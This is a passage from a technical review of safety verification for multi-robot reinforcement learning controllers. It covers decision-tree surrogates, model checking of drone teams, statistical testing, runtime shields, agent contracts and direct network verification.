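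Farooq and Iqbal also allow for a calibration error of 0.08 points. They multiply it by 21, the number of pairs in a team of seven, and treat the result as below the 1% threshold. But 21 × 0.08 is 1.68 points, which exceeds the threshold even without the collision risk. If the same error applies to each of the 10 pairs in a team of five, it adds 0.8 points to the 0.3%, and the total of 1.1% also exceeds the threshold.

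The sum of the pairs' risks is a valid limit only if each risk is correct for a pair *within the team*. A two-drone model leaves out the exact positions and memories of the other three drones. Farooq and Iqbal represent the influence of those drones with frequencies estimated from recorded episodes, which can hide situations that only a group produces.

Suppose two robots collide if one of them fails to give way for three steps in a row, and the recordings show that robots fail to give way in 10% of steps. If the model draws a new action at random at every step, its collision risk per encounter is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that one robot in ten is stuck in a jam and can't give way, while the others always do. The recorded frequency is still 10%, but the actual risk is also 10%, a hundred times the model's figure. To model this correctly, an engineer would have to know beforehand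 that jams matter and record separate frequencies for robots in jams.

Other conditions are also fixed. The drones start at positions chosen uniformly at random on the grid, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered starts could give different results. They tested safety only with a communication range of 8. They expect to need a different decomposition for more than seven or eight drones, and they estimate that a more realistic model with continuous motion would have 10 to 100 times as many states.

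### Intervals and contracts

Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their bounds are provably conservative. They suggest that interval models and contracts between agents could strengthen the results.

An interval model replaces each estimated probability with a range, and PRISM then calculates the worst result possible within those ranges. Farooq and Iqbal propose 99% confidence intervals for the actions of neighbouring drones. They estimate that the limit on the collision probability would rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still below 1%, and that the calculation would take two to three times as long.

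That estimate relies on intervals 3 to 5 points wide, from 1,000 recorded episodes with a median of 87 records per situation. That is too few records for such narrow intervals. If a drone never takes a certain action in 87 records, the 99% interval for that action extends from 0 to about 6%, and if it takes the action half the time, the interval is more than 25 points wide. Half of the situations have fewer than 87 records, so the limit could easily be above 0.8%.

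Each interval also has its own 1% chance of missing the true value, so about ten of 1,000 intervals would probably miss. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) includes an example that controls for this, with 1,000 combinations of state and action and a 10% chance of error allowed in the overall result. The paper calculates that estimating a transition probability to within one percentage point takes 124,292 samples per combination. Its formula actually gives about 62,000, which is still some 700 times the drones' median.

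More recordings would not account for disagreements between the tree and the network. To include them, the engineer could estimate the intervals from the network's own actions in each situation and use the tree only to sort situations into groups. The result would then apply to the network, provided that its action probabilities stay within the intervals regardless of what happened earlier in the episode. A robot that remembers being stuck may not meet that condition, because its memory can change how it acts in the same situation.

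A contract is a promise about one agent's behaviour that the others can rely on. In Farooq and Iqbal's example, a drone sends an "avoid" message with at least 90% probability whenever another drone is within distance 3. The model checker can then assume this behaviour instead of an average over recorded neighbours. Larger teams could benefit most, because the pairwise calculation would no longer have to treat the drones as independent.

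Someone still has to show that the networks satisfy the contract. A proof for the trees would again have to be transferred to the networks. If the networks are tested instead, 29 independent encounters in which the drone always sends the message are enough to support the 90% figure with 95% confidence. But the contract has to hold in every kind of encounter it covers, including jams, so 29 well-spaced encounters aren't enough. The argument must also avoid circularity if each drone satisfies its contract only as long as the others satisfy theirs.

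### Simulating the networks directly

Farooq and Iqbal mainly defend their approach with simulations, in which the networks have nearly the same safety results as the trees. They take this as confirmation that the proved properties transfer. But these simulations already test the networks directly. An engineer who wants to show that the networks collide in fewer than 1% of episodes can run them and count the episodes with collisions, without a proof about the trees.

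By the sampling rule, 299 independent episodes without a collision give 95% confidence that the collision risk per episode is below 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. With five drones, 299 episodes require at most 299,000 decisions.

Farooq and Iqbal ran far more episodes than that. A collision rate of 0.2% over 10,000 episodes means about 20 collisions, which puts the risk below roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence. The simulations therefore establish, without the trees, that the networks meet the safety requirement in the simulator. They also include all five drones at once, so they don't need the assumptions behind the pairwise models.

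The six comparisons give some reason to trust the results for the other twelve properties, which have no simulation results in the table. But the differences range from 0.1 points for collisions to 4.4 for capturing all targets, and the remaining properties would be easy to evaluate on the same 10,000 episodes.

Simulating a network directly is an established method. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, in which a program runs a formal model of the task, queries the network for each action, and calculates the statistical error of the result. If the model is small enough, a model checker can query the networks in every reachable state. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) does this for three agents on a 4 by 4 grid. Farooq and Iqbal chose trees because they think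 such methods cannot handle decentralised communication.

Simulation results depend on the conditions tested. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) stresses that its conclusions are only as good as the coverage of the sampled conditions. If one starting position in 10,000 leads to a collision, 299 random episodes have a 97% chance of missing it. Confirming that a risk is very small also takes very many episodes.

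Model checking can calculate a tiny probability exactly and include every starting position, but the result loses this precision when applied to the networks. To keep the added risk below one in a million for five drones over 200 steps, the disagreement rate would have to be below one in a billion. Confirming this rate would take at least about three billion independent tests, a thousand times as many as testing the networks for collisions directly.

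The trees are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. When the model checker finds a starting position from which the trees collide, the engineer can simulate the networks from the same position to see whether they collide too. The trees don't have to match the networks closely for this, because the simulation shows directly what the networks do from that position. If the networks avoid the collision, the check has taken only a few seconds of simulation.

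Testers can also find promising test cases without a surrogate. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for starting positions where the agents' Q-values conflict. If two agents share a reward, but one predicts 100 points from its best action and the other predicts only 20, at least one prediction is wrong. On four benchmark tasks, tests from such positions usually exposed more failures than random tests or an evolutionary search. But the failure rate in tests chosen this way doesn't show how often failures occur in normal use. The method also looks only at the start of an episode, so it can miss a jam that forms later among robots whose predictions agreed at first.

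## Ways to certify what is actually deployed

An engineer who can't show that a network behaves like its surrogate has other ways to prove properties of the controller on the robot. The surrogate can replace the network, or run alongside it and override it when necessary. The engineer can also prove a bound on how much the two can differ, or verify the network directly.

### Putting the surrogate in control

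When a decision tree controls the robot, a proof about the tree applies directly. Bastani and colleagues prove that a slightly repaired version of their 31-node tree never loses at a toy version of Pong, however long the game lasts. A ball bounces without friction around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The ball's vertical speed is always between 1 and 2 units per step.

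An endless game can't be checked step by step, so Bastani and colleagues prove a statement about a single bounce and extend it by induction. If the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps, the time the slowest ball takes to travel down the screen and back up. The same statement applies after each return, so the ball keeps returning forever. The proof needs the minimum speed because a ball that hardly moved vertically could take any number of steps to come back.

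To prove the statement, they write out the 40 steps as one formula. The tree's tests compare readings with constants, and the ball flies in straight lines between bounces, so the formula contains only linear inequalities. A solver called Z3 searches for a starting state from which the ball does not come back. If none exists, the statement is true for all of the infinitely many starting states.

Z3 did find one, the failure near the edge of the screen mentioned in the section on fidelity. Besides the extra test described there, Bastani and colleagues found that lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also removed the failure. Every check took less than five seconds. This second repair changes the game rather than the controller, so the proof is valid only with the longer paddle. On a real robot, such a repair would mean changing the hardware.

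Bastani and colleagues' safety proof for the pole on a cart is much weaker. The tree has to keep the pole upright while the cart moves to the right. The proof covers the first ten steps of a 200-step episode and uses a linear approximation of the physics. They don't show that the pole returns to a state similar to its starting state, so the proof can't continue past step ten. They suggest looking for such an argument in future work.

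Running the tree also doesn't remove the need for an accurate model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that provable guarantees apply to the model, not to the actual system.

### Editing a tree before using it

A readable controller is easier to correct than a network. *MSVIPER* (Roth, Liang and colleagues, 2022) extracts decision trees for wheeled robots that drive among obstacles and people. It adapts VIPER to collect data in several simulated environments instead of one. For indoor driving, each tree takes 213 numbers as input, 210 of which describe where the obstacles were at the last three time steps.

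In obstacle avoidance, a tree with 411 nodes earned 0.30 points per step, about the same as its network's 0.29. In a harder task, finding and following a person in a warehouse, the tree earned 0.19 and the network 0.46.

Some of the trees made the robot freeze in front of obstacles. To fix this, a program found every leaf that commands a stop when the obstacles are standing still, and replaced the stop with a turn on the spot, away from the side with more obstacles. In one tree with 319 nodes, changing 12 of them reduced freezing from 100% of trials to 5%. In another tree with 1,429 nodes, 11 changes reduced a measure of left-right oscillation from 96% to 6%.

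Roth and colleagues tested these edits in trials but did not prove that the edited trees are safe. Searching all the leaves can establish what the tree does in any single situation, but given the remaining 5%, this probably isn't enough to predict whether the robot gets stuck. An edit can also introduce a new fault, so an engineer who relies on a proof has to repeat it after every edit, as Bastani and colleagues did.

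For groups of agents, *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* presents its trees as replacements for the networks. It argues that extraction must be fast for people to correct the trees repeatedly, but it offers no proof that the trees are safe.

Farooq and Iqbal could avoid the transfer problem in their drone study by letting the trees fly the drones. This would reduce performance only modestly, since the trees did only slightly worse than the networks. The models of drone pairs would then have to use recordings of drones flown by the trees.

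### Letting a verified program override the network

Replacing a network can greatly reduce performance. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, keep the network in control and run a verified program beside it. The program is a simple surrogate, usually one or a few linear formulas. It acts as a shield by overriding the network whenever the network's next action would take the system outside the states the proof covers.

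This set is an inductive invariant, and it has to meet three conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, the program's action leads to another state in the set.

Suppose a robot drives toward a wall, and each step of braking reduces its speed by 0.1 m per step. From 0.3 m per step, it travels another 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 m before stopping. The program always brakes, and the invariant is the set of states in which the gap to the wall is larger than the stopping distance. Braking keeps the robot in this set because each step reduces the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount.

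Now suppose the gap is 0.5 m, the speed is 0.3 m per step, and the network's next action is to keep that speed. This would leave a gap of 0.2 m and a stopping distance of 0.3 m. The robot would not hit the wall on that step, but a crash would become unavoidable, so the shield brakes instead. The robot slows to 0.2 m per step, which leaves a gap of 0.3 m and a stopping distance of 0.1 m, and the network can choose the next action.

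The proof covers the network and the program working together, and it doesn't depend on how well the program imitates the network. A poor imitation may override the network more often than necessary, but the robot stays safe.

### Finding the program and the invariant

Zhu and colleagues start with a formula whose constants are all zero. They run it in a simulator, compare its actions with the network's, and adjust the constants to bring the two closer. Unsafe states carry a large penalty. For an inverted pendulum, the result was

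force = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity,

which pushes the pendulum back whenever it leans or falls to one side.

A pendulum has infinitely many states, so nobody can list the ones in the invariant. Zhu and colleagues instead define it as the set of states where a polynomial E is zero or negative. A solver looks for coefficients that make E positive in all unsafe states and zero or negative in all starting states. E must also never increase when the program acts, so a system that starts in the set can't leave it.

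If the solver fails, the method tries a smaller range of starting states and fits a new formula there. It repeats this until the successful pieces cover all starting states, then joins them with if-else tests. A pendulum with a stricter limit on its swing needed three pieces. The method is not guaranteed to finish, because the pieces can keep getting smaller.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each. In seven of them, the network never failed and the program never intervened. Here are six of the other eight:

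| Task | Failures, network alone | Interventions | Extra computing time | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
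| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield prevented all the failures. Even in the worst case, the oscillator, it intervened in only 1.9% of the five million decisions. The main argument for keeping the network is that, with the shield, it settled faster than the program alone, more than three times as fast in the driving task.

Interventions can outnumber failures because the network may repeat its mistake. In the platoon of eight cars, the program corrected an unsafe action and the network output another unsafe action at the next step, until the cars reached a state that the network could handle. Every intervention in this task was necessary, compared with 74% for the oscillator.

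A higher-degree polynomial usually allows a larger invariant and fewer interventions, but it is harder to find. For the eight cars, the solver took 173 seconds with degree 2 and 540 seconds with degree 4, and it found nothing in two hours with degree 8. Raising the degree from 2 to 4 reduced interventions from 43,952 to 37,990. Both counts are far above the 1,080 in the table, which also uses degree 4. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the low intervention rates may not carry over to other networks or conditions.

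### What a shield depends on

A shield has to predict where each action leads. Zhu and colleagues do this with equations of motion, in time steps of 0.01 seconds, and allow for disturbances up to a fixed size. If the real disturbance is larger, the robot can leave the invariant before the shield reacts. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shielding methods typically assume known dynamics, which engineers seldom have. Its method uses ranges of transition probabilities estimated from samples, like the interval models in the previous section, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

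An override can also interact badly with the rest of the robot. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a safety system that brakes hard when the car strays from its planned path and gets too close to an obstacle. Another component protects the steering by limiting how fast it can turn the wheels at low speed. On a sharp turn next to a concrete barrier, the car could not turn quickly enough and headed for the barrier. The safety system slowed it down, which limited the steering even more. The car could get stuck in the middle of the intersection, stopping and starting, even though each component did what its designers intended.

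### Shields for several robots

In each of the two platoons, one network receives the whole group's state and controls every car. In a swarm, each robot decides for itself, and whether its action is safe can depend on what another robot does at the same moment.

Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway, and each can go or wait. It is unsafe only if both go. A central shield with access to both choices can allow the other three combinations. If each robot has its own shield, with no information about the other robot's choice, both shields have to forbid "go", and neither robot gets through.

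*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with contracts like the ones in the previous section. The robots' promises together must imply that the whole group is safe. If the second robot promises to wait until the first is through, the first robot's shield can allow it to go.

Adalat and colleagues check all the robots' promises together to avoid circular reasoning, since each robot relies on the others' promises. They turn each promise into a small finite-state machine that enters a bad state when the robot breaks it, and combine these machines with a model of the environment. They then look for an inductive invariant for the group, which is a set of states where each robot can have its own list of permitted actions. Any combination of actions from these lists must keep all the promises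 and lead back into the set. With such an invariant, the robots don't need to coordinate while they run, provided that each can work out its own list from what it observes.

Earlier methods were more restrictive. According to Adalat and colleagues, Melcer and colleagues' method starts with one safe combination of actions and adds actions to each robot's list as long as every combination stays safe. In the doorway, it could let one robot go only by making the other wait. Brorholt and colleagues' method puts the robots in a fixed order and lets each rely only on guarantees about the robots before it.

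Adalat and colleagues tested their shields on six tasks, including trains, warehouse robots and a platoon of cars. In one task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third crosses to a goal. Until it reaches the goal, the third agent must always be able to get back. Its shield can let it into the doorways only with promises from the other two agents, which might otherwise step off their plates. For three of the six tasks, no set of independent shields could guarantee the required property.

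The proof guarantees safety, and the experiments measure only how much reward the agents earn under that guarantee. Where ordinary local shields were possible, contracts raised the reward close to that of agents with a central controller and a central shield.

Finding a good contract takes the most computation. With ten candidate promises per robot, five robots have 100,000 possible contracts and twenty have 10²⁰. Adalat and colleagues limit the search to short promises and a fixed number of contracts. In their largest tasks, they examined up to 12,001 contracts and certified up to 390. They plan to look for ways to find good contracts without an exhaustive search.

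The guarantee also holds only if every robot chooses permitted actions and the model includes every possible outcome of those actions. If a jammed wheel keeps a robot in a doorway it had committed to clearing, the actions permitted to the other robots may no longer be safe. An engineer can add such faults to the model, but the shields then have to be safe under those faults too, which leaves fewer permitted actions.

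Robots in a swarm usually see only part of the situation. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents shields for this case. With the best shield, the agents had no collisions in the tests and still reached many of their targets.

### Proving how far the network can differ

Shields need extra software on every robot. An engineer who wants to run the network alone can try to prove that it agrees with the surrogate for every reading in some region, instead of measuring agreement on samples. This is usually called equivalence verification, or differential verification if the proof allows a small difference.

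A tree makes the task easier to divide, because each leaf has one action. The engineer has to prove that the network also prefers this action for all readings that lead to the leaf. Suppose the example robot's tree turns away when the gap *g* is below 1 m, and the network's score for turning away exceeds its score for approaching by

3 tanh(2 − g) − 2 tanh(5 − d).

For any gap between 0 and 1 m, the first term is at least 2.28. The second term subtracts at most 2, whatever the distance *d* to the target. The difference is therefore at least 0.28, so the network never approaches in this leaf. If the leaf extended to 1.5 m, the first term could be as low as 1.39 and the proof would fail. The tree and the network would then really disagree, because the network approaches when a neighbour is 1.5 m away and the target is 1 m away.

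Larger networks need a solver. Bastani and colleagues timed a robustness test, which measures how much the readings can change before the controller picks a different action. The test took less than 2.9 seconds per situation for the Atari Pong tree. For a network with the same seven inputs, the solver Reluplex needed between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Each of these times covers four runs of the solver.

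A tree the size of those in the drone study has about 1,800 leaves. With five actions, the engineer has to compare the tree's choice with four others in each leaf, which requires about 7,200 proofs. At the speeds Reluplex reached in the four situations it finished, these proofs would take between six hours and two weeks. Reluplex was state of the art in 2018, so newer solvers may be much faster. But a leaf can cover a far larger range of readings than a small change around one situation, which makes each proof harder.

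For a swarm, this kind of proof has an important advantage over a fidelity score because a network and a tree that agree on every possible observation also agree in a jam, no matter how often jams occur or how many robots there are. If the network has memory, the proof must also cover every hidden state the network can reach.

Complete agreement is unrealistic when the network and the tree are known to disagree on some decisions, as in the drone study, but the proofs can still help. Where the proof for a leaf fails, the engineer can list every action the network might take in that leaf and have the model checker assume the worst of them at every step. The resulting limit holds for the network however often it disagrees with the tree, but it may be too high to be useful if the list includes flying toward a neighbour.

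With continuous actions, the engineer can treat the difference between network and surrogate as a disturbance. Suppose a surrogate halves the robot's distance *x* from a marked point at every step, and the network's movement never differs from the surrogate's by more than 0.1 m. Under the network, the next distance is at most

0.5x + 0.1.

A robot that starts within 1 m of the mark is within 0.6 m after one step and 0.4 m after two, and this bound approaches 0.2 m. It holds for any number of steps, whereas the bound from the disagreement rate grows with the length of the episode. The errors don't accumulate here because the surrogate's movement keeps correcting them.

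### Verifying the network directly

The most direct approach is to verify the neural controller itself, without a surrogate. Reachability analysis, for example, calculates a set containing every state the robot could be in after one step, then another set for two steps, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the number of steps calculated.

The calculated set is usually larger than the true one, because exact shapes are too complicated to store. If each step makes the set 10% too wide and nothing shrinks it again, it is more than a hundred times too wide after 50 steps. Zhu and colleagues used a program and an invariant because they found the network verifiers of 2019 ineffective for controllers that have to be safe indefinitely in a complex environment.

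Proofs that a network brings a robot to rest were harder still. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of only one method for networks, which divides the possible states into small cells and checks them one by one. On the pole and cart, their own method for trees took 3.9 seconds. After more than ten minutes, the cell-by-cell method had covered only a fraction of 10⁻¹⁵ of the same volume.

If the task has a finite model, a program such as COOL-MC can query the network in every reachable state, as Gross did for three agents on a 4 by 4 grid. The network can be any size because the program needs only its outputs, but the number of joint states limits the method. Gross's agents have at most 4,096 combinations of positions, while five robots on a 20 by 20 grid have about 10¹³. Checking them all at a million per second would take almost four months, and including velocities, messages or memories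 would add more states.
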